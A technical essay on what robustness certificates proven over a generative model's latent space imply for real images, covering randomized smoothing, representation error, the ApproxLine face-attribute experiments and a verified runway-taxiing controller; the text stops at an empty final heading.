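# What robustness certificates over a generative model's latent space say about real images

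## What a latent-space certificate proves, and about which images

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network's output keeps a stated property for every input in a stated set. It proves nothing about inputs outside that set. For an image classifier, the property is usually that the label stays the same. For a network that steers a vehicle from camera images, it may be that the vehicle never enters an unsafe state. Interest in such proofs grew because an adversary can usually make an image classifier return a wrong label by altering a correctly classified picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. Many early defenses came without proofs, and most of those later failed against stronger attacks, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

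A generative model is a network trained to produce images that resemble its training data. A latent-space certificate covers every image the model produces from a given region of its input space, such as one face turned through a range of angles or one road under many kinds of light. The proof covers a real photograph only if the model can produce that exact image from that region.

### Generators and encoders

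The relevant part of a generative model is its generator, a network g that turns a short vector of numbers z into an image g(z). The vectors z make up the latent space. Two ways of training a generator appear repeatedly in the certification literature.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs the generator with a second network called the discriminator. In the original design, from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the discriminator's output D(x) is the probability that an image x came from the training data rather than the generator. The two networks are trained against each other, the discriminator to spot generated images and the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Neither network maps an image back to a latent vector.

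A variational autoencoder, introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), does include such a map. Its encoder takes an image to a latent vector (strictly, to a probability distribution over latent vectors), and its decoder turns latent vectors into images. Training raises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the training images. The decoder is a generator in the sense above. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) remark in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that its architecture hardly differs from a GAN generator's; the main difference is the training. Either kind of generator can also be conditional, meaning it takes a second input besides z, such as the distance to the car ahead, and generates an image to match.

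### Proofs over balls of pixels

Most certificates concern a ball of images around one photograph x:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = y.

Here f is the classifier, y the label, ‖x′ − x‖ the total change in pixel values, and ε a small number. A verifier is a program that tries to produce such a proof. Exact verifiers always determine whether the classifier is stable on a given ball, but they work only on modest networks. Conservative verifiers can handle larger networks but sometimes fail to certify a ball on which the classifier is stable. Some conservative methods use a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function's output changes per unit change of its input. If the classifier's scores can change only slowly, a large lead for one class cannot vanish within a short distance.

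Randomized smoothing takes another route. It replaces the classifier f by a majority vote: add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, run f on each noisy copy, and return the most common label. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote cannot change within the radius

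R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R comes to about 0.64. The proof asks which classifier, among all those with these vote shares, is easiest to push over. The answer is one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the push. With two classes, a push of length d lowers that classifier's winning probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is below σΦ⁻¹(pA). Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so in practice one estimates them by sampling, and the guarantee holds with a high probability that the user chooses.

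The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it still applies if we put a generator in front of the classifier and add the noise to z. R is then a distance in latent space.

These methods handle only small pixel balls. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, smoothing classified 49% of test images correctly with a proven radius of 0.5. Even a radius of 1.0 allows a change of only 8 brightness steps (out of 255) in each of 1,000 pixels. Snow on a street sign changes the picture far more. A ball wide enough to hold the snowy picture would probably also hold pictures of other signs, and a classifier should not give them all the same label.

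### Putting a generator in place of the ball

In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) argue that many real-world changes to an image are virtually impossible to describe with equations. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) make the same case for weather in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, using the example of a snowy street sign. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) wanted to certify visible changes, such as the orientation of a head, because earlier work had mostly certified invisible ones. All three groups use a trained generator to describe the set of changed images.

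The resulting certificate is short. Choose a region Z of latent space, the latent neighborhood, which may be a ball, a box or a line segment. Then prove that

for all z in Z, f(g(z)) = y.

To prove a latent-space certificate, one connects the generator's output to the classifier's input and gives the verifier the combined network, whose only input is z. Image generators commonly end in S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, which existing verifiers bounded too loosely, so Wu and colleagues had to devise a new refinement method.

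The problem is now a standard exercise. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists a benchmark in which a conditional GAN generates an image of a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and the verifier must show that the GAN's own discriminator estimates roughly that distance from the image. A solved instance therefore establishes that two learned models agree with each other, without involving any camera images.

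A proof of this kind depends on the choice of generator. Robustness is usually defined around one test image at a time. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) define it for all real images of a category, using a generator's random output as a stand-in for those images. Their definition requires that, with high probability over a random latent vector z, every latent vector within a given distance of z yields a correctly classified image. They state that this relies on the generator producing a wide variety of images, nearly all of them realistic, and on similar latent vectors giving similar images. To test realism, they showed 100 generated digits to five people, and 96 of the digits were legible enough to be identified correctly. For variety, they mostly pointed to the general success of GANs.

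Fijalkow and Gupta then sampled from the generators to score several digit classifiers. A small one got 99.79% on the standard test set and 98.89% on digits from one GAN, but only 92.82% on digits from a second GAN, whose training data included rotated, sheared and shifted digits. They also trained two GANs in the same way on disjoint halves of a larger dataset, got nearly the same scores from both, and concluded that the dependence on the generator is mild. That experiment rules out luck in the choice of training images, but it cannot detect a kind of digit that both GANs leave out, and the drop to 92.82% is evidence that such omissions matter.

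Wu and colleagues acknowledge the obvious limitation that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, a caveat that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats. They argue that failures are informative, because the verifier returns a specific z when a proof fails, and a person can look at g(z) and judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This is an advantage, but only when a proof fails. A successful proof comes with no image to inspect, and an image that the generator cannot produce will never turn up as a counterexample.

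### Three gaps between generated and real images

The range of a generator g is the set of all images it can output. For a real image x, the representation error δ is the distance from x to the nearest image in the range, or the minimum of ‖x − g(z)‖ over all z. Coverage is the share of real images that lie in the range or within a stated distance of it. The certificate applies only to the images g(z) with z in Z, a smaller set within the range.

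Real images can miss the range altogether. Take a generator with 100 latent numbers that outputs a color image of 64 by 64 pixels, which is 12,288 numbers. Its range is a thin sheet in the space of images and has zero volume. Arjovsky and Bottou proved this for generators built from affine layers and the usual activation functions. If the generator has a Lipschitz constant L, there is a short argument, found in *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020):

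1. Write m for the number of pixel values. Place the latent space inside m-dimensional space as a flat slice, like a sheet of paper in a room. The slice has zero volume.
2. Extend g to the whole m-dimensional space with the same constant L, which a classical theorem of Kirszbraun permits.
3. Cover the slice with balls whose total volume is below some small number η. This is possible for any η, because the slice has no volume.
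4. The extended map stretches distances by at most L, so it sends each ball into a region of at most Lᵐ times the ball's volume. The whole range fits into a volume below Lᵐ·η. Since η can be as small as one likes, the range has volume zero.

Photographs are not random points in pixel space, though, so zero volume alone does not show that they miss the range. Arjovsky and Bottou cite strong evidence that real images also crowd onto a low-dimensional surface. They go on to show that two such surfaces, after an arbitrarily small random shift, overlap at most in a negligible part of each. On that picture almost no photograph is exactly a generated image, and the literal wording of a latent certificate applies to almost none. But the two surfaces may still lie extremely close together, and closeness is what δ measures. Looking at samples is a poor substitute for measuring it: *Reducing the Representation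 Error of GAN Image Priors Using the Deep Decoder* (2020) warns that a GAN with visually appealing outputs may have significant representation error on particular images. (Normalizing flows, which are generative models built as invertible maps, have none by design, as Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, point out.)

A generator may also omit whole kinds of image that appear in its training data, a training failure called mode collapse. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) examines object classes that GANs drop in this way. Arjovsky and Bottou's account of training objectives helps explain why GANs are prone to it. Maximum likelihood training heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to images in the data, but barely penalizes one that also produces fakes. The original GAN objective corresponds to a symmetric measure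 of difference that never exceeds log 2, so the penalty for leaving something out is limited. If a generator of street scenes never produces a pedestrian, a certificate for a braking controller over its entire latent space can be valid yet cover no images of pedestrians. Average representation error may not reveal the problem, because a rare kind of image contributes little to the average even if the generator renders it badly.

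Even for images that the generator can produce, a certificate over a latent ball of radius 1 covers moderate changes to an image only if latent distance tracks change in meaning. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, argue that it does, because latent vectors break images down into meaningful factors such as illumination or the features of an object, so the size of a latent change measures how far those factors are altered. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) disagrees, giving the example of BigGAN, a large image generator, where moving the latent vector z changes the content of the picture arbitrarily unless one first constrains the latent space. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, say that when a GAN stands in for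 a camera, a box of noise values corresponds to no clear range of conditions.

The unit of latent distance is arbitrary. The generator g′(z) = g(10z) has the same range as g, but a certified latent radius of 1 for g becomes 0.1 for g′, with the same images inside. Fixing the distribution of z during training removes this ambiguity, but equal latent distances can still correspond to unequal changes in the image. In the sets that Wu and colleagues certify, the generator also rescales the radius separately for each input image, so the same stated radius corresponds to different amounts of change around different photographs.

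A generator can also produce images that no camera would ever take. The proof remains sound, but it is harder to obtain because the classifier must handle these images as well. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the latent vector, so that the generator produces exactly one image for each physical state of the system. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a generator no longer models the environmental variation that made the problem hard. They keep a few latent variables and tie each one to a physical quantity with a known range.

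### Carrying the proof to a nearby real image

A proof about generated images can sometimes reach a real image close by. Let the margin m(x) be the score that the classifier gives to the certified class y minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive exactly when the classifier returns y. Suppose the margin has Lipschitz constant L. Then for any real image x and any latent vector z,

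m(g(z)) − m(x) ≤ L·‖x − g(z)‖,

and rearranging gives the transfer inequality:

m(x) ≥ m(g(z)) − L·‖x − g(z)‖.

If the right-hand side is positive, the classifier labels x correctly. So if a verifier proves that the margin is at least γ everywhere on Z, the guarantee extends to every real image within distance γ/L of some generated image from Z.

A user needs the size of the margin, γ, whereas proving f(g(z)) = y establishes only that the margin exceeds zero. The user also needs the distance to the nearest image generated from Z. This can be larger than the representation error δ, because the nearest image in the generator's range may come from a latent vector outside Z, where nothing has been proved. L is also hard to obtain. Cohen and colleagues note that bounds on a network's global Lipschitz constant tend to be very loose for expressive networks, while the exact local constant is intractable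 to compute in general. An overestimate of L keeps the inequality true but shrinks the distance it certifies.

As an example with two pixels, let the generator be g(z) = (z, 0), so that its range is the horizontal axis, which has no area in the plane. Let the classifier's score be x₁ + 10·x₂ − 0.5, where a positive score is correct and the score serves as the margin. For every z in [1, 2], the score of g(z) is z − 0.5, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the certificate holds on the whole interval.

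The real input (1.5, −0.2) has a score of 1.5 − 2 − 0.5 = −1, so the classifier gets it wrong. The input is not an outlier by the usual measures. Its representation error is 0.2, and the nearest generated point, (1.5, 0), comes from z = 1.5, in the middle of the certified interval. The margin at that point is 1, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the vector (1, 10), which is √101, or about 10.05. The transfer inequality guarantees only that the real input's score is at least 1 − 10.05 × 0.2, or about −1.01. This bound is very close to the true score, but because it is negative, it doesn't guarantee a correct classification. The guarantee around (1.5, 0) extends only to a distance of 1/10.05, just under 0.1. At z = 1, the end of the interval with the smallest margin, the margin is 0.5 and the distance is half as large.

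Fawzi and colleagues define two kinds of robustness. In-distribution robustness is the smallest change that flips the label while keeping the image in the generator's range, and unconstrained robustness is the smallest change of any kind that flips it. At (1.5, 0) the first is 1, because the label changes at 0.5 along the axis, and the second is about 0.1. The certificate covers only movement along the axis. If the coefficient 10 in the classifier were 1,000, the certificate over [1, 2] would still hold, because x₂ is zero on every generated input, but the unconstrained robustness at (1.5, 0) would fall to about 0.001.

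## Proving a face classifier stable along paths through latent space

The certificate in the two-pixel example covers movement along a single line. Mirman and colleagues proved statements of the same form about pictures of faces, using a line through the latent space of an autoencoder. They take a photograph and its mirror image and run both through the encoder, which gives two latent vectors e₁ and e₂. The latent neighborhood is the segment between them:

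Z = {e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁) : 0 ≤ α ≤ 1}.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the decoder g typically generates images of a head turning from one side to the other. The verifier has to determine whether a classifier, such as one that detects baldness, gives the same answer along the whole path. The 2020 preprint called the verifier ApproxLine, and the published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), renamed it GenProve.

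### Why a convex set around the path fails

Verifiers that scale to large networks usually track a convex set that contains everything a layer can output. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Boxes are convex, and so are zonotopes, which are roughly boxes with slanted sides.

A convex set can represent Z exactly in latent space, where Z is a straight segment, but the decoder maps that segment to a curved path through image space. Any convex set that contains both end images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average. For a face turned left and the same face turned right, that average is a double exposure that the decoder never produces. The verifier must then prove that the classifier gives the right answer on the double exposure too, and there is no reason to expect that it does. A tighter convex method doesn't help, because even the smallest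 convex set around the path includes the average.

Mirman and colleagues checked that this was the obstacle rather than a shortage of computing power. They adapted the networks to MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, so that two precise convex methods (Zonotope and DeepZono) would fit on their graphics card. Both methods finished in time on 100 pairs of digits, but neither proved anything. An exact method solved the same queries perfectly.

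### Segments, boxes and probabilities

The exact method relies on the decoder and the classifier consisting of linear layers and ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. A linear layer keeps a straight segment straight, and a ReLU layer bends it only where the input to some unit crosses zero. So one can cut the segment at the crossings, and every piece stays straight. Sotoudeh and Thakur had used this property in 2019 to verify networks exactly along a line. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and better generators tend to produce more pieces.

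ApproxLine saves memory by replacing each run of short neighboring pieces with a box around them. To pass a box through a layer, it computes the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. A box is imprecise because it also contains points off the path, but it takes only as much memory as two points, however many pieces it replaces. Before each convolutional layer, the program goes through every chain of more than 1,000 points and groups the pieces into boxes. It closes the current box when it reaches a piece above a set percentile of length, or when the box already spans enough points. With the percentile at zero, the method is exact. If the GPU runs out of memory, the program raises the percentile and starts again. The collection of pieces and boxes need not be convex, so it can follow the path's bends and leave out the double exposure of the two end images.

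The method can also bound the share of the path on which the classifier gives the desired answer. Suppose we draw α uniformly from 0 to 1. Each piece then carries a weight, the probability that the random point falls on it. Cutting a piece divides its weight in proportion to length. A linear layer keeps a uniform distribution on a segment uniform, so a single number per piece is enough. When a box replaces several pieces it takes over the sum of their weights, but the information about where inside the box the probability sits is lost. The bounds at the output are

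lower bound = e + weight of the boxes that lie entirely in the desired region,

upper bound = e + weight of the boxes that at least touch it,

where e is the weight of the straight pieces, or parts of pieces, with the desired answer.

Mirman and colleagues illustrate this with images of two pixels:

1. The decoded path runs from (1, 2) through (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5) and (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2). Its four pieces have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.
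2. A ReLU layer sets negative coordinates to zero. The pieces on either side of the short one cross zero halfway, so each splits into two pieces of weight 0.1. That makes six pieces.
3. The first five lie close together. The program replaces them with the box in which x₁ runs from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 2 to 4.5, with weight 0.6. The last piece, from (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2), keeps its weight of 0.4.
4. The final layer computes the scores s₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and s₂ = x₁ − 0.25x₂, and the desired answer is class 1. In the box, s₁ is at least 1 and s₂ at most 0.5, so all of it counts. At the end point (3.5, 2), s₁ is 2.75 and s₂ is 3, so the last piece does not lie wholly in class 1.

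If we count only whole regions, the lower bound is 0.6. We can tighten it by cutting the last piece where the two scores meet. On that piece, s₁ stays at 2.75 while s₂ rises from −0.125 to 3, so class 1 has the higher score on the first 92%. Its exact share of the path is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.968. A single box around the entire path would give s₁ between 1 and 4 and s₂ between −1.125 and 3. These ranges overlap, so the bounds would be an uninformative 0 and 1.

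### The experiments

The 2020 experiments used 64-by-64-pixel images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labeled for 40 attributes. The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the attribute classifier had 24,676. The autoencoders had 32 or 64 latent dimensions. Some were variational autoencoders, and others, called CycleAE, were trained with an adversarial method.

The main measurement was attribute consistency, the probability that the classifier gives the same answer on the decoded image at a uniformly random point α on the path as on g(e₁), the decoded image at the start. On 100 pairs of portraits with matching labels, ApproxLine bounded the average consistency within an interval narrower than 0.002 in under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of the graphics card's 12 gigabytes of memory, and a fast convex method called HZono again proved nothing.

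Sampling, which decodes many random points on the path and counts how often the classifier keeps its answer, often ran past the 60-second limit. This was partly because Mirman and colleagues required an interval of width 0.002 with 99.99% confidence. If the true share is 95%, that takes about 720,000 samples by the usual approximation. An interval ten times as wide needs a hundredth as many, so a user who can accept a width of 0.02 hardly needs a verifier. But ApproxLine can show that the classifier keeps its answer at every point on the path, which no number of samples can.

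The turning-head test compared four autoencoders on one face and its mirror image. Even with the worst autoencoder, the classifier provably gave the correct answer along the entire path for 32 of the 40 attributes. The other eight were actual failures, where its answer changed somewhere along the path. Computing the probability bounds took less than 50 seconds per autoencoder, and the upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.000003.

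Another test added a mustache to a single face by moving its latent vector along a direction estimated from 80,000 training images. The labels for 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stayed the same along the whole path. The label "no beard" held on between 83.522% and 83.528% of it.

The networks had almost 100,000 neurons, orders of magnitude more than those in earlier work on probabilistic verification, but network size still limits the approach. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications*, Hanspal (2023) attributes the reliance on boxes and probabilities to the computation needed to push a segment through a useful decoder, and prefers an invertible head. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that methods that carry probability distributions through a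 network still scale less well than methods that carry sets.

### Which photographs lie on the path

None of these proofs covers the photograph that the test starts from. The path begins at g(e₁), the decoder's reconstruction of the photograph. When Mirman and colleagues display a path, they show the originals at the two ends, next to the reconstructions. The encoder compresses 12,288 pixel values into 32 or 64 numbers, and the decoder has to fill in whatever was lost, so the original is generally outside the certified set, as is any other photograph of the same person. The transfer inequality cannot extend the results to these photographs, because the published results are probabilities and yes-or-no outcomes, without margins.

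Attribute consistency is also weak because it uses the classifier's own answer on g(e₁) as the reference. If the decoder gives a bald man some hair and the classifier outputs "not bald" along the whole path, the consistency is 100% even though the answer is wrong for the man in the photograph. A broken decoder that drew the same face for every latent vector would also score 100%. The head-turning and mustache tests avoid this by comparing with the photograph's label, although the classifier is still run only on decoded images.

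The decoder can also cause a proof to fail. In the head-turning test, the four autoencoders got different results with the same classifier, and the CycleAE with 64 latent dimensions did best. The differences must come from the autoencoders, which might, for example, add a smile to a face as it turns. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge this. One can test a classifier with a trusted generator, test a generator with a trusted classifier, or trust neither and test whether the two agree.

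To trust the generator here, we have to believe that the images along the path show the person from other angles. Mirman and colleagues describe this as the ideal case, but their method doesn't check it. The path also ends at a mirrored portrait, which usually differs from a real photo of the same person facing the other way, because mirroring reverses the hair parting and the direction of the light as well as the pose.

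### What 95% of a path means

One example property from Mirman and colleagues is that the classifier detects an attribute with probability at least 0.95. This probability is over α, the position on the latent segment. It would equal the share of head poses at which the classifier detects the attribute only if the head turned at a constant rate as α increased.

In the paper's two-pixel example, the first piece of the path is about 2.24 units long and the second 0.5, yet both have weight 0.2, so the image changes about 4.5 times as fast on the first piece. Suppose a decoder turns a head from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right and covers the middle 30 degrees in 5% of the segment. A classifier that fails on exactly those frontal poses would get a correct certificate of 95%. But it would fail on a third of real faces in this range if all angles were equally common, and on most portraits if most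 were frontal.

The problem extends beyond faces. *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2021) concludes that evaluations of a generative model must account for the curved geometry of latent space. ApproxLine's experiments use a uniform distribution along the segment, but its mathematics would allow a different one. If someone measured the real distribution of head poses along the path, the method could bound the share of decoded poses that the classifier gets right.

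The headline consistency can also hide failures because it is a mean over all 40 attributes. A classifier could fail completely on two of them and still reach 95%.

### From one path to the whole latent space

A segment between two latent vectors is a tiny part of a latent space, and other early proposals tried to cover far more. *Generate and Verify* (2020) argues for using learned generators to represent whole categories as well as changes to an image, because nobody can formally specify what it means to classify pedestrians correctly.

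Checking whether a classifier meets Fijalkow and Gupta's definition of robustness would mean sampling latent vectors and running a verifier on the ball around each. About 10,000 samples would estimate the share of balls that pass to within roughly 0.01. Each run on a medium-sized network took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, so at 30 seconds each, 10,000 runs would take about three and a half days for one classifier. Fijalkow and Gupta called this infeasible for comparing classifiers and did not attempt it.

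They searched instead for violations, which are pairs of nearby latent vectors whose images the classifier labels differently. A random local search and a gradient-based search each found such a pair in less than a minute. If both digits are legible, the pair exposes a fault even if the generator leaves out many kinds of digit.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that two networks trained for robustness, which had seen only standard digits, do well on digits from the GAN trained on rotated and shifted ones, scoring 93.17% and 94.78%. But three ordinary networks trained on the same standard digits scored between 92.82% and 93.80%, so only one of the robust networks clearly did better.

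In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) put the decoder of a variational autoencoder in front of the network under test and used existing tools to search the latent box [−c, c]ᵈ, where d is the number of latent dimensions. Their main test case was a small classifier for FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, for which they wrote 20 properties. One required any image classified as a sneaker to score higher as a sandal than as a shirt.

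Most of the violations the tools found without the decoder looked like noise, while many of those found with it looked like clothes. Toledo and colleagues measured realism by reconstructing each image with a larger autoencoder and scoring how similar the result was to the original. Adding the decoder raised the median score from under 0.1 to over 0.6.

This measure of realism is limited because the scores come from another autoencoder trained on the same pictures. The violations tended to score even higher than the real test images, perhaps only because one autoencoder can easily reproduce another's smooth output. Toledo and colleagues also found that images from decoders with only one or two latent numbers scored slightly higher, which they attribute to the images being less diverse. A generator can therefore get a higher realism score by producing less varied images.

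The proofs used a decoder of that kind, with two latent variables and 24 hidden neurons. Toledo and colleagues kept it small so that every tool could run on it, and replaced its final sigmoid with a ReLU approximation. The tools had proved nothing about the classifier on its own. With the decoder in front, the verifier nnenum produced 25 proofs. This count must include repeats, because there were only 20 properties and each tool ran five times on each. The proofs cover at least five distinct properties, over a two-parameter family of clothing pictures.

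The box had c = 3, which contains about 99.5% of the latent vectors randomly drawn by a model with two latent numbers. With the same c and 512 latent numbers, the size Toledo and colleagues used for a drone's camera images, the share falls to about 25%. Both percentages are shares of the images the model generates. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) add in *VeriFlow* that variational autoencoders are not generally designed to map common images to the center of latent space and rare ones to the edge, so a box around the center may miss some common photographs.

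Toledo and colleagues state that a generator used for proofs must produce every input that can occur, though it may also produce others. A generator used to find faults should instead produce only inputs that can occur, or the faults will be spurious. Their decoder was trained to imitate its data, which does not ensure that it can produce every possible input. They write that further studies are needed to guarantee a faithful model of the inputs.

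## A runway-taxiing controller verified on generated camera images

The proofs so far concern one image at a time. A controller that steers from a camera works in a loop, since each command moves the vehicle and so changes the next image. Small errors can add up until the vehicle leaves the road, even if none looks serious alone. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) proved properties of the whole loop for an aircraft taxiing down a runway. They trained a conditional GAN to generate a camera image from the aircraft's position, connected it to the controller, and computed everywhere the aircraft could go.

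The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with a camera on its right wing, moving at 5 meters per second down runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. Two numbers describe its state. The crosstrack position p is its distance in meters to one side of the centerline, and the heading error θ is the angle between its nose and the runway. A small network estimates both from an image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle:

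φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

When θ is in degrees, φ is too. An aircraft 5 meters off center and pointing straight ahead gets a steering angle of −3.7 degrees, which at this speed turns it back toward the centerline at about 3.7 degrees per second.

Katz and colleagues set out to prove two properties. P1 requires that the aircraft never leaves the runway, which extends 10 meters to either side of its center. P2 requires that the controller guides the aircraft toward the center. Both properties concern the aircraft's position, which is easy to bound. Earlier work on this controller searched for sequences of pixel noise that would steer the aircraft off the runway, but such a search gives no guarantee, and pixel noise doesn't resemble skid marks or a change of light.

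Katz and colleagues took the images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 at 10,000 random states, with p between −11 and 11 meters and θ between −30 and 30 degrees, along a 200-meter stretch that begins about 300 meters down the runway. They cropped each image, converted it to grayscale, and shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels in a way that brightens the runway markings. They then shifted each image to an average brightness of 0.5, so that neither the generator nor the controller has to handle differences in overall brightness.

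### Three generators

The generator takes the state variables p and θ and two latent numbers, each drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 in training. The latent numbers account for variation that the state doesn't capture, mainly the aircraft's distance along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centerline is in view.

Katz and colleagues first trained a DCGAN, a standard convolutional design that produces good images. Most verifiers need fully connected layers with ReLUs, so the team then trained two smaller generators of that type, each with four hidden layers of 256 units. They trained the adversarial generator against the DCGAN's discriminator. They trained the supervised generator to match the DCGAN's output pixel by pixel, with a small extra reward for images that the discriminator scored as real.

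Katz and colleagues then compared simulator images with the closest image that each generator could produce. The DCGAN and the supervised network produced close matches. The adversarial network seemed to produce only views of the runway between two dashes, which is mode collapse. They therefore used the supervised network for the proofs. It learned only from the DCGAN's images and the discriminator's scores, so any kind of view that the DCGAN can't produce may well be missing from the supervised network too.

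### From steering ranges to a guarantee

Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs. Cutting up the controller's own input space would be hopeless, because even two intervals for each of the 128 pixels would make 2¹²⁸ cells. The two-dimensional state space is manageable, and the proof goes as follows:

1. Cut the state space into 128 × 128 = 16,384 rectangular cells, each about 17 centimeters by half a degree.
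2. For each cell, run a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all allowed latent pairs. The verifier splits its inputs again and again until it knows both extremes to within 0.0001.
3. Compute where the aircraft can be one time step Δt later. The position changes by vΔt·sin θ and the heading by (v/L)Δt·tan φ, where v is the speed and L, also 5 meters, is the distance between front and back wheels. Sine and tangent both rise over the relevant range, so the extremes of θ and φ give the extremes of the new state.
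4. Record every cell that overlaps this region as a possible successor.

The check for P1 marks every cell beyond 10 meters as a failure, then repeatedly marks every cell with a marked successor until nothing changes. No sequence of generated images can take the aircraft off the runway from an unmarked cell. A marked cell is inconclusive because steps 3 and 4 round outward.

Every position on the runway was safe if the heading error was reasonably small. The marked cells on the runway lie near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outward, and the network is probably not at fault for them. At 9.5 meters from the center with a heading 20 degrees outward, perfect estimates give a steering angle of about −15.8 degrees. An aircraft that holds that angle for a second still drifts another meter and crosses the edge.

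For P2, Katz and colleagues started from all positions on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees and repeatedly computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. The set of reachable cells shrank for 16 seconds and then stopped changing, leaving a small region of nearly straight headings around the center. The aircraft stays in this region because its cells lead only to each other.

The verifier allows the worst latent pair at every step, so the proof covers every sequence of generated images, even one where a centerline dash flickers in and out from one second to the next. A taxiing aircraft doesn't need a guarantee that broad. But the aircraft crosses the 200-meter stretch in 40 seconds, and whether it stays near the center after that depends on the rest of the runway looking like the part in the training images. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future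 work.

### Searching for the nearest generated image

Since the guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce, Katz and colleagues measured how well those images match the simulator's. For each training image oᵢ, with known state sᵢ, they computed

dᵢ = min over z of ‖oᵢ − G(z, sᵢ)‖,

where G is the generator. This is the representation error δ, restricted to generated images of the same state.

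Katz and colleagues used the verifier to find the nearest generated image. The distance is a convex function of a ReLU network's output, so the splitting procedure that finds the extreme steering angles can also find the smallest distance to within a chosen tolerance. The usual method, gradient descent from some starting z, can get stuck at a poor z and overstate the distance. With the verifier, a large dᵢ is a property of the generator and can't be the result of a failed search.

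Recall at a radius r is the share of training images with dᵢ ≤ r. Recall at zero would be uninformative because floating-point images are unlikely to match exactly, so Katz and colleagues plot it for a range of radii. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel changes from white to black, or that all 128 pixels change by about 9% of the brightness range each. Most of the measured errors were spread out, as in the second case.

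They computed the curve for the two small generators and compared the DCGAN only by eye. The supervised network's distances were smaller and more tightly grouped than the adversarial network's. Its worst error was a slightly wrong angle for the runway's edge line, in a state near the boundary of the state space. The adversarial network's worst error was leaving out large sections of a centerline dash.

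Other measures of coverage usually judge a generator by random samples, so this exhaustive search gives unusually strong evidence about the images it was applied to. But those were the training images, on which a generator tends to do better than on new ones. Pixel distance also doesn't measure how the difference between images affects the controller. A faint missing dash might add little to the distance and still change the position estimate by meters. The transfer inequality would turn dᵢ into a limit on the steering error, but it requires a Lipschitz constant for the controller, which Katz and colleagues don't compute.

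### Why a collapsed generator makes the proof easier

Suppose the aircraft is 5 meters off center and pointing straight ahead. Suppose the network estimates its position at between 4.5 and 5.5 meters when no dash is in view, but sometimes at −1 meter, on the wrong side of the centerline, when one is. If the network estimates the heading correctly, images without a dash give steering angles between −4.1 and −3.3 degrees, all of which turn the aircraft back toward the center. Including images with a dash extends the interval to +0.74 degrees, which turns the aircraft toward the edge. The collapsed generator never produces images with a dash, so a verifier using it never checks them.

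More generally, if one generator's images for each state are a subset of another's, its exact steering intervals and reachable sets lie inside the other's. Any safety property that holds for the larger set of images therefore holds for the smaller one, but the reverse may not be true. A generator that produces a single fixed image per state would be the easiest to verify. In practice, a collapsed generator may also produce strange images that the other doesn't, which can make a proof harder. Katz and colleagues did not repeat the proof with the collapsed network, so the size of the effect for the runway controller is unknown.

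Katz and colleagues did shrink the set of images in another way. The supervised generator often produced visual artifacts for latent values near the edge of the square, so for the proofs they cut the range of each latent number from ±1 to ±0.8, which leaves 64% of the original area. This cut, too, can only make the properties easier to satisfy. They checked that it did not significantly worsen recall, which is the right check because the proofs can't show whether the smaller square leaves out images that matter.

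### One image per position

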